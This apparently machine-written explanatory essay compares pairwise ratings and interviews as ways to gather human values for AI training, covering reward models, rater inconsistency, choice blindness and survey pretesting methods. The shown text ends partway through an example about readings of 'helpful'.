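# Eliciting Human Values for AI Training Through Interviews Rather Than Pairwise Ratings

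## Pairwise ratings, reward models and interviews

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgements of their answers. In the standard method, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. This judgement is called a pairwise rating. Software uses many of these ratings to produce a way of scoring any answer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

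A pairwise rating is quick, but it records only which of two responses a person prefers. Interviews take longer and let people explain in their own words what they prefer, why, when they would change their mind, and whether they had any view before being asked. Survey researchers have spent decades studying how people answer questions and how wording changes the answers, and some AI researchers now argue that their field should borrow those methods. It is still disputed whether interviews give developers better information about what people value, or just more information at greater expense.

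### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father has early dementia and asks whether to tell the children, aged nine and twelve. The model produces two answers. Answer A is short and warm, and suggests first asking the father what he would like the children to know. Answer B is a page long and includes sample sentences for each age. A rater reads the request and both answers and clicks A. The dataset gains one record, which contains the request, the two answers and the mark "A".

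The developer then trains a reward model on these records. A reward model is usually a language model with its final stage altered so that it outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they didn't choose. The developer next uses the reward model to train the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes new answers to many requests, and the reward model scores them, though raters never see most of them. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from its starting point.

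*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard one and says it assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and fits the chatbot directly to the pairs. It makes the same assumptions because it uses the same kind of data and the same formula.

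The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2.4 and 1.4 give the same probability as 1 and 0. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), which is 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

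During training, each rating changes the scores, and more surprising ratings change them more. Suppose A already scores 1 point above B, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will click A. A click on A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, while a click on B pulls them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 click A, the two forces cancel (73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The gap between two scores therefore represents how a vote split, or how the reward model predicts it would split for answers that nobody has rated.

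### What the mark leaves out

A split of 73 to 27 gives a score gap of 1 whatever caused it, and the causes can be quite different. Perhaps 73 raters firmly want the short answer for a family in this position, and 27 just as firmly want the long one. Perhaps all hundred are torn, and each would pick A about three times in four. Or perhaps they all hold the same values, but 73 took "better" to mean kinder and 27 took it to mean more informative.

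Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A developer might reasonably adapt the model to different users if raters differ in their values, but should fix the question if they only read a word differently.

Pairwise ratings also fail to record how strongly raters feel. If all hundred raters find A slightly better, nobody clicks B, so nothing pulls the scores back together and the gap can grow well past 1. If 73 strongly prefer A and 27 click B with little conviction, the gap settles at 1. Some rating forms add a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", which recovers part of this information. Doubt is harder to record. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, an introduction to survey methods for AI researchers, note that many labelling tasks have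 no "skip" or "don't know" option, though the form for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF, had one.

The dataset also omits any conditions the rater may have had in mind. Answer A might be right for the nine-year-old and answer B for the twelve-year-old, or A might be right only while the father can still speak for himself. The dataset doesn't record the reason for the choice either, so the reward model has to infer from other pairs whether the rater chose the answer for its warmth, its brevity or its respect for the father's wishes. With enough varied pairs, the model may infer the reason correctly, but it may also learn to reward something incidental, such as length.

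For many requests, none of this matters much. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other. They also accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. They worry about requests like the one from the worried son or daughter, where the choice depends on values and where they find raters systematically inconsistent.

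### How far developers still rely on ratings

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model, which normally includes a short account of training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic describes workers on outside platforms who help to improve its models. It lists "preference selection" first among their tasks, before safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so human choices between answers still play some part. But Anthropic's stated goal for later training is that the assistant behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a public document that the company wrote. Anthropic does not report there how many ratings it uses or how much they count beside the constitution. Its 5.2 models came out in November with a training summary that, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, does not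 differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

OpenAI discloses less on this point. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) states that OpenAI's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, and that this reasoning helps them follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. It also attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. The training section doesn't specify who or what does the grading, and it mentions neither pairwise ratings nor AI judges. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed material from "human trainers and researchers" among its training data, a phrase that could cover ratings, written examples or both.

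The absence of ratings from a summary of a few paragraphs is poor evidence that a company has stopped using them. The cards suggest that both companies now use written principles to state how a model should behave, and that at least one still pays people to choose between answers. Neither company discloses how much it relies on each method.

Training can use written principles in ways that need fewer human raters. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its picks replace some of the human picks used to train the reward model. A rubric is more specific. Someone lists the points that a good answer to a particular request must cover, and an AI judge checks the answer against the list. For mathematics and code, a program can often test the result without relying on anyone's preferences.

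When training uses principles and rubrics, people contribute at an earlier stage, by writing the text that a machine then applies to thousands of answers. Somebody has to decide what that text says. Interviews can now be used in a way they could not when reward models learned only from clicks, because an AI judge that can read a principle can also read what a person told an interviewer. A verbal reward model is a language model that scores behaviour after reading a person's own words about what they value.

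### Where the idea came from

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes a case for asking people to judge examples instead of explaining themselves. It argues that human values are too complicated to write down as simple rules, and that people may be unable to report reliably the reasoning behind their intuitions. They may still be able to judge particular cases, and a machine could learn the pattern from a large number of those judgments. Anyone who proposes interviews has to answer this argument, because interviews rely on people explaining their reasoning, which they may do badly.

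Irving and Askell did not think that direct judgements were good enough either. They expected such answers to come mainly from fast, intuitive thinking, whereas developers want a mixture of intuition and deliberation. They suggested that asking which of two options a person prefers may be less accurate than asking which one the person prefers in light of a given argument. They also noted that people lack specialist knowledge and that some problems are too long for anyone to work through. An interviewer can slow a participant down and raise a consideration the participant had missed, but cannot draw out medical knowledge that the participant does not have.

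Irving and Askell favoured debate as the remedy, with two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question and a person judging which gave the most true and useful information. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so they proposed experiments with people in every role and called on social scientists to help design them. They announced the paper on OpenAI's website and added that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers.

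Their experiments concerned debate, but one informal trial is also relevant to interviews. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science, one honestly and the other dishonestly, with very little interaction with the lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never corrected the mistake because the debater did not know what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. This anecdote from two debates proves little about method, but a rater alone at a screen can misread a question in the same way, and the developer will see only which response the rater chose.

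Eckman, Plank and Kreuter made the connection to surveys explicit five years later. A labelling screen looks much like a web survey, with a question and a fixed set of answers. As they acknowledge, survey researchers ask people many different questions, usually about themselves, to estimate something about a population. Raters instead answer the same question repeatedly, usually about an object such as a photograph or a text, and the developer wants to predict the labels of cases that nobody has labelled. But asking which answer is more helpful is close to asking for an opinion, and in both settings the data are useful only if the answers reflect what people actually judge. Eckman and colleagues were surprised at how little AI research had drawn on what survey methodologists already knew.

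### Four steps in answering a question

Much of that knowledge rests on a simple account of what happens between hearing a question and answering it. A person has to understand the question, recall whatever bears on it, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to the answers on offer. Survey designers use the account to find out where a question fails. They put a draft question to someone and then ask how that person understood it and arrived at the answer. The method is called cognitive interviewing, and a question about an answer already given is a probe. CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the American public health agency, includes a sample probe for each step. Applied to the rating about the father with dementia, the steps look like this:

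| Step | What the rater has to do | What can go wrong | Probe from CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Work out what "better" asks for | The rater takes it to mean "kinder"; the developer meant "more useful" | "What do you think this term means?" |
| Recall | Think of relevant facts and experience | Only the most recent illness in the rater's own family comes to mind | "How did you remember that?" |
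| Judgement | Weigh warmth against detail | The rater stops at the first acceptable reason | "How sure are you about that?" |
| Response | Turn the verdict into a click | The rater wants A for one child and B for the other, and the form has no such button | "How did you pick an answer to that?" |

People do not always go through the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues point out that seeing the answer options can lead a person to reinterpret the question or think of something new. Some people also take shortcuts, such as settling on the first answer that seems reasonable, which survey researchers call satisficing. A rater who does this can give the same ratings as a careful one.

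Police forces use a different technique with nearly the same name, the "cognitive interview". The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1980s to help witnesses remember more of an event, for instance by picturing the scene again or recounting it in reverse order. Survey designers use their interviews to learn about the survey question rather than an event.

### Repairing the ratings or replacing them

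Recommendations to use interviews in AI training cover two separate proposals, and arguments for one often get credited to the other.

Eckman and colleagues observe that many surveys go through weeks or months of drafting and testing before launch, and suggest that the same testing could improve the instructions and prompts that raters see. In the dementia example, a few dozen interviews might show that people disagree about what "better" means. The developer would then rewrite the instruction, or ask about kindness and usefulness separately, and continue collecting ratings. The interview transcripts would not be used as training data.

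There is some evidence that the design of a labelling form can affect the model trained on its data. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Kern and co-workers, who randomly assigned people to different versions of a form for labelling tweets. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and another split the questions across two screens. The two-screen version produced more labels of both kinds, and models trained on its data did better on several measures. Kern and co-workers varied the layout without interviewing anyone, so their experiment doesn't show whether interviews are a good way to find design choices that help.

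The more ambitious proposal is to use the interview itself as the training data. A participant explains what a good answer to the son or daughter would do, when that would change, and where they have no view. The developer then gives the transcript to a verbal reward model, or extracts principles from it for an AI judge to apply. Developers might then use ratings only as a supplement, or not at all.

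CDC says interview studies typically involve 20 to 50 people, whom researchers choose for their particular qualities or experiences, because the aim is to find problems in a question rather than to make estimates. Interviewing thirty such people can show that "better" has at least two meanings, but not how many of a chatbot's users favour each one. A developer who wants training data to represent those users must interview far more of them, and each additional participant adds to the cost.

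Irving and Askell's doubt about self-report also matters more when interview transcripts are the training data than when interviews are used to repair a rating form. Someone repairing a form can treat a participant's explanation as a clue, try a new wording and see whether the confusion goes away, so a wrong explanation does little harm. When a model is trained on the transcript, a wrong explanation becomes part of what it learns to satisfy. The long record of interviews improving survey questions is therefore a fair argument for interviewing people before a rating project begins, but it does not show that transcripts can replace the ratings. To show that, a developer would need to find that interviews predict people's judgements better than ratings bought with the same money.

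## Checking whether existing ratings record stable preferences

Before paying for interviews, a developer can check whether its existing ratings record stable preferences. The simplest way is to ask raters some of the same questions again. If a rater chooses the short answer about the father with dementia on Monday and the long one on Friday, with nothing changed in between, Monday's choice was a poor guide to what that rater values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should run this kind of check before refining how they combine ratings, because no method of combining them can recover a preference that the raters never had.

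### Repeating, rewording and reversing

The most direct check is to repeat some items within each rater's normal work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of what each rater sees, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. The share of matching answers is the test-retest agreement. They estimate that a project buying 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would need 500 more, which would add only $250 to its $5,000 budget.

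The check also gives only a rough picture of any one rater. The paper recommends 15 to 20 repeats per person, which requires 300 to 400 ratings from each if 5% are repeats. Even with 20 repeats, someone whose true agreement rate is 80% could easily score between 60% and 95%. It is better for describing a whole dataset or catching the worst raters than for ranking the rest.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on how the developer phrased it. Both versions must ask for the same thing, which is harder than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair, but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because completeness is an extra requirement. If half the raters see each version and the results differ, the wording probably influenced the ratings. Showing both versions to the same person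 some days apart costs more, but identifies which raters are sensitive to the wording.

Showing a pair again in reverse order catches raters who favour a position on the screen, since someone who picks the left-hand answer both times has chosen A once and B once. Studies differ on how common this is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias towards the first or second response, while *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that people scored whichever response came second slightly higher. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But those raters were judging how similar two responses were, which may be easier than judging which is better.

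A rater can pass all three checks and still mislead the developer. Someone who always picks the longer answer will do so again on a later day, under new wording, and with the sides switched. Someone who consistently reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend will also pass.

### No opinion, or an opinion made on the spot

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no view on, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that the same people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one occasion to the next. Many of them seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

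In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. They cared about the gambles, but they weighed the odds and the prize differently when choosing than when pricing. Slovic later called such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference gives some information about a person's values, but it may change if the question changes.

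It is difficult to tell from a rating dataset whether raters have a mild preference on every pair or firm preferences on some pairs and none on the rest. Suppose test-retest agreement is 68%. Raters might have a mild preference on every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time. Their two answers would then match 68% of the time: 64% when both go to the favourite (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% when both go against it (0.2 × 0.2). Alternatively, raters might have firm views on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Their answers would always match on the firm pairs and match half the time on the others, which also gives 68% (36% + 32%).

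A developer could reasonably train on all of the data if raters have mild preferences, but would want to discard nearly two-thirds of it if they are answering at random. Repeating each pair once can't distinguish these cases. Presenting each pair ten times would work much better, because mild preferences would produce splits of around eight to two, firm preferences ten to zero, and random answers around five to five.

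### How often people change a pairwise choice

A test-retest agreement rate of 68% is realistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 (68%). They stuck with their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, that gap could be chance, and people could also choose a tie, so not every mismatch was a reversal. Still, the result led the researchers to leave out the "slightly better" ratings when they trained and tested their reward model.

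Larger studies have examined moral decisions, where the repeated question is also a choice between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the main study, the patients differed in details such as years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. People answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients' left and right positions swapped and the facts reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

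In that study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. This measure gives higher figures than test-retest agreement because it can't fall below 50%. If everyone gave their usual answer 86% of the time, two answers from the same person to the same case would match about 76% of the time.

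Haste doesn't seem to explain much of this inconsistency. On the hard cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and these departures clustered where a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent. Someone who thinks both patients equally deserving can pick a different one tomorrow without having changed their mind.

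In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to a repeated case roughly 6% to 20% of the time, again more often in cases with more trade-offs. Allocating kidneys is very different from rating chatbot answers, so neither study gives an error rate for RLHF. The general pattern that people are almost perfectly consistent on clear cases and less consistent on close ones is more likely to carry over.

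### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two existing datasets. They had few options because the most widely used preference datasets rarely show a rater the same item twice. In PRISM, people held live conversations with language models and scored each response from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Neither dataset's scores are pairwise ratings.

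In the best-known example, a person in PRISM typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to think of a value that would explain these scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This change is easier to understand, because the reply could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

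The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes such as not reading the response, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These proportions deserve little weight. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but their method made that result almost certain.

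A rater's scores on a 100-point scale can also change a lot without changing which answer the rater prefers. A rater who scores two answers 60 and 40 this week and 90 and 70 next week has raised both scores by 30 points but still prefers the first answer.

The paper's overall inconsistency rates are harder to use than its examples. For PRISM, it reports that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%) received scores at least 15 points apart. A robustness check in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%), and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same response. Another 70 had the same prompt but different responses, so their different scores aren't necessarily inconsistent.

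The PluriHarms rate of 35.7% (240 of 673) has a similar flaw. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt asked for something worse than the other, so their scores should have differed. By the scoring rules in the appendix, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 673 cases, as the researchers thought a rater should. Those cases count as consistent in one analysis and inconsistent in the other.

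The three remaining pairs are better evidence, because the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a near-paraphrase of it. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but a small difference in meaning is unlikely to explain a 100-point gap.

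Another claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped different prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. A rater who gives 95 to a dangerous request and 10 to a harmless one on the same theme looks inconsistent by this measure, even though they may just be responding to the difference between the requests.

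The researchers then drew panels of five raters and compared the verdicts of mixed panels with those of panels from one half or the other. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. The more consistent half also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. So the choice of raters clearly affects the verdict, but this doesn't establish that the stricter half was right. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

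### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of their choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. People did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, the rate was 87%.

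Failing to report a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. To report one, a person had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, with only one of them on the screen, and then say the page was wrong. Someone could choose for a good reason, forget the exact wording and trust the software. In 69 of the 200 cases, the written justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on display. Some people may also have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Asking people to choose again later could test whether the choices were arbitrary, but Wu leaves that to future work.

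The 91% figure is not an error rate for ratings, because an ordinary rating platform records the click and doesn't switch the answers afterwards. The result matters more for interviews. In 42 cases, people gave reasons that matched the answer they had rejected, including one person who praised it as "specific and accurate" when it had its facts wrong. An interviewer who asks "why did you prefer this one?" will usually get a fluent reply, but fluency is weak evidence that the reply explains the choice.

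### Whether the errors average out

Developers have a natural answer to all this, which is that they don't depend on any single click. Suppose each of five raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

A panel of five mediocre raters is fairly accurate, at 94%. Projects that collect only one rating per pair get some of the same benefit, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs and random rating errors partly cancel out.

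The argument depends on raters making their errors independently. Suppose instead that all raters judge the same four of every five pairs correctly, but choose the worse answer in the fifth because it is longer. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time too, even with five thousand raters.

In the PluriHarms data, the effects of wording on individual raters sometimes cancel out in the group average and sometimes don't. When raters scored two differently worded requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of them gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual swings cancelled almost exactly, leaving group averages of 48 and 49. On the reactor requests, the wording pushed people in the same direction, so averaging about 90 raters still left a 15-point gap, with averages of 80 and 65.

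Broukhim and colleagues found that averaging made both readers' and listeners' scores much more reproducible, but the preferred answer still depended on whether people read or heard it. They collected scores for pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, with some people reading the answers and others listening to them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reproducible, the reliability of written-answer scores rose from 0.24 for one rater to 0.74 for the average of about nine. But longer answers still got higher scores, and so did answers that came second. The average scores of readers and listeners favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

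Wu's other main experiment measured how much random errors in the ratings harm reward models. Wu took a public dataset of about 160,000 pairwise ratings, reversed a randomly chosen share of them, and trained reward models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the ratings reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved with 16% of the ratings reversed, and the larger model's with 33%.

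The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. In the pair where 73% of raters choose A, the score gap is 1. If a random fifth of the clicks are reversed, A's share becomes 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64%, and the gap falls to 0.57, but the reward model still ranks A first. The order disappears only when half the clicks are reversed, and at that level Wu found that using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random.

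Errors in real ratings are unlikely to be random, though. The kidney studies suggest that they are more common in close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps weakened it much less. The test on close calls probably overstates the danger, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while a rater guessing at random would get half of them right. The effect of real errors may well fall somewhere between the results of the random test and this one.

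### Modelling the noise instead

A more sophisticated reply is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters. They can give each rater a reliability number c, and multiply the score gap by it:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (r_A − r_B)))

A rater with c = 1 follows the ordinary formula. A rater with c = 0 has a 50% chance of choosing either answer whatever the scores, so that person's clicks have no effect on training, which is the right way to treat a non-attitude. The model can also include a similar number for each item and a term for which answer appears on the left.

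Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these tools but argue that they blur an important difference. A single scale of noisiness covers both non-attitudes, which should be excluded, and constructed preferences, which call for a better question. This criticism slightly understates what the models can represent when the data allow it, but ordinary rating data often don't. If the model estimates c from how often a rater agrees with everyone else, a person with unusual but firm values gets the same low number as a person who clicks at random. Repeated items would separate them, because the person with firm values would give the same unusual answer twice. A developer who wants to use a richer noise model therefore has more reason to run the audit.

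A model can estimate how strongly raters favour longer answers, but the estimate doesn't show whether this preference is a mistake. Raters may find the detail useful, or they may be skimming and taking length as a sign of effort. Someone has to decide which it is before subtracting the effect of length from the ratings.

Keswani and colleagues met the same limit when studying how people's choices changed over time. Some participants relied increasingly on whichever fact about the patients mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should favour their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what they believed, in which case the later ones are better. A developer should use methods that resist noise if the changes are random, but give recent choices extra weight if people have really changed their minds. Five sessions of choices weren't enough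 to tell which explanation was right, and Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers would also need to collect people's reasons.

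## Choosing what to ask about and testing the wording

An interviewer can ask for more than reasons. After reading the two answers about the father with dementia, a participant could say which is better, why, what matters in general when a relative falls ill, or how a chatbot should handle every request of this kind. Someone training a model wants to predict how the participant would judge new answers, and some of these replies help much more than others.

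### From a single reaction to a general rule

A participant who prefers a short, warm answer to another answer will probably make the same choice between close copies of the two, but that choice predicts little else. The trainer needs many more pairs to learn why the participant made it.

When a participant gives a reason for her preference, the trainer can make a more specific prediction and test it. Suppose she prefers A because it suggests asking the father first. If the trainer moves that suggestion from A to B and shows her the new pair, she should switch to B. This check is worth doing because some of Wu's participants wrote fluent justifications for answers they had rejected.

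A general value applies to more situations. Someone who believes that ill people should control who knows about their illness will probably also want a chatbot to be discreet about a friend's cancer. But they may also believe that children deserve the truth, and neither value is enough to decide what to tell a frightened twelve-year-old whose grandfather wants to keep his diagnosis secret. Many people would endorse both values, so knowing that a participant holds them does little to distinguish that participant from others. Interviews can also capture a person's traits without predicting their choices.

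A rule can settle the conflict for a whole class of cases. An AI judge can directly apply "If the ill person can still decide, suggest asking them before telling anyone" and reach a definite verdict on thousands of requests, but thousands of those verdicts could be wrong. For example, the participant may drop the rule on hearing that the ill person still drives the children to school. Some projects use "values cards", which fall between a value and a rule because they record what a person thinks important in a particular kind of situation.

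An interviewer can work through all four in one conversation, starting with a reaction and ending with a new case where the participant's rule might fail. The trainer should also keep some of the participant's judgements out of the training data and check whether the rule predicts them, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether a plausible rule is correct.

### Whether the values exist before the interview

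All this assumes that the participant has a value to report, an assumption the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff examined in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). Some researchers work as if people hold "articulated" values, meaning a ready answer to almost any question, so the researcher only has to ask clearly and avoid influencing the answer. Others assume that people hold a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for each unfamiliar question. Fischhoff also described a middle position, in which people have stable views but overlook part of what a question involves.

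Fischhoff thought the right assumption depended on the question. People are more likely to have articulated values when an issue is familiar, affects them personally, and has few and fairly certain consequences. A parent who has told two children about a grandfather's dementia may know exactly what a good answer would contain, while a 22-year-old rater who has never faced the situation has to work it out on the spot. Putting a price on protecting a distant wetland is harder still. Fischhoff (2005) later discussed psychologists' criticisms of surveys that ask for such prices, and the alternatives they proposed.

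Interviewers can do damage by misjudging whether a participant's view is settled. If they take a half-formed view for a settled one, they will record an answer that means little. They may also shake someone's confidence for no good reason by continuing to raise new considerations when that person's view is already settled. When a participant does need help to form a view, the interviewer becomes partly responsible for that view.

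The dispute also affects how to interpret disagreement between interviews and ratings. If people construct some preferences while answering, as Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a participant could sincerely choose B on a rating form and defend A in an interview, so the mismatch would not show which method had failed.

### What people said while choosing who gets a kidney

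Some of the researchers behind the kidney surveys also interviewed people making the same kind of choice. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then chose between two patients three times, explaining their choices as they went. A short program built the first pair from two facts the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from cases on which people in the Boerstler study had often changed their minds.

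The interviews revealed differences in reasoning that a rating form would have missed. In one of the shared cases, two participants chose the same patient, one because that patient had waited longer and the other because the patient had a dependent. If the waiting times had been reversed, only the first participant's reasoning would have favored the other patient.

Half the participants treated some fact in a way that simple models can't represent. Researchers often predict these choices with a linear model, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model counts each extra child as much as two years on the waiting list. It will rank a patient with two children above a patient with one child who has waited a year longer. But one participant thought that having any dependents mattered and the number did not, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations."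 On that view, the patient who has waited longer should come first. Other participants cared about dependents only if they were young, or about waiting time only once it approached the five to ten years that people typically survive on dialysis.

A more flexible model could learn these patterns from choices, given enough pairs of the right kind. In an interview, a person can reveal one in a sentence, which is perhaps the best argument for asking about reasons. But Keswani and colleagues collected only three choices from each person, so they could not test whether the reasons predicted further choices. They also note that unmentioned considerations may have influenced participants.

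Their results offer some support for the idea that people work out their values as they go. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant, two of them when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter." Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The sample is too small to show how common such changes are, and asking for reasons may have caused some of them.

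Asking directly for a general rule worked less well. After the three choices, participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, from following their gut to giving each fact a weight. Many picked the weights but could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. Participants also often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The researchers learned more from what participants said about particular patients, which is a good reason to start an interview with cases and move on to rules later.

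### Testing a question before using it

Even a well-chosen question can fail because people read it differently, and cognitive interviews can show those different readings. In *Cognitive Interviews*, a guide for the University of Michigan's survey researchers, Alcser and Conrad (2007) have participants think aloud while they answer and also respond to probes.

To test a rating task, the interviewer would show the participant the same screen that raters will use and ask them to think aloud while reading and choosing. The interviewer says little beyond "keep talking" until the participant has chosen, and then asks probing questions. Scripted probes are the same for every participant, so that the team can compare the replies. Spontaneous probes follow up something particular, such as a long pause over one word. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) treat the choice between scripted and spontaneous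 probes as a major part of planning these interviews, along with what to ask and when.

The team then looks for misunderstandings and rewrites the question. Each new version needs interviews with new people, since a rewrite can introduce new problems. Ideally, the team repeats this until it finds no more serious problems, though the budget may run out first.

Survey researchers have traditionally made do with 5 to 15 of these interviews, fewer than the 20 to 50 that CDC describes. Such small samples can easily miss a fault. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, modelled the chance of finding one from how many people it affects and how often an interview exposes it in those people. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

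P(fault found) = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

Here p is the share of people affected, d is the chance that an interview with an affected person exposes the fault, and n is the number of interviews. If a misreading affects a third of raters and half of interviews with affected raters expose it, ten interviews have an 84% chance of finding it. If it affects only a tenth of raters, the chance falls to 40%, and even 50 interviews would miss it about 8% of the time. Blair and Conrad also drew samples of different sizes from real interviews and found that larger samples consistently exposed serious problems that small ones missed.

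### Three readings of "helpful"

Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C, to the dementia example. A is short and warm, B offers sample sentences for each child, and C explains clearly how the disease progresses. Three raters compare every pair under the instruction "Choose the more helpful response."

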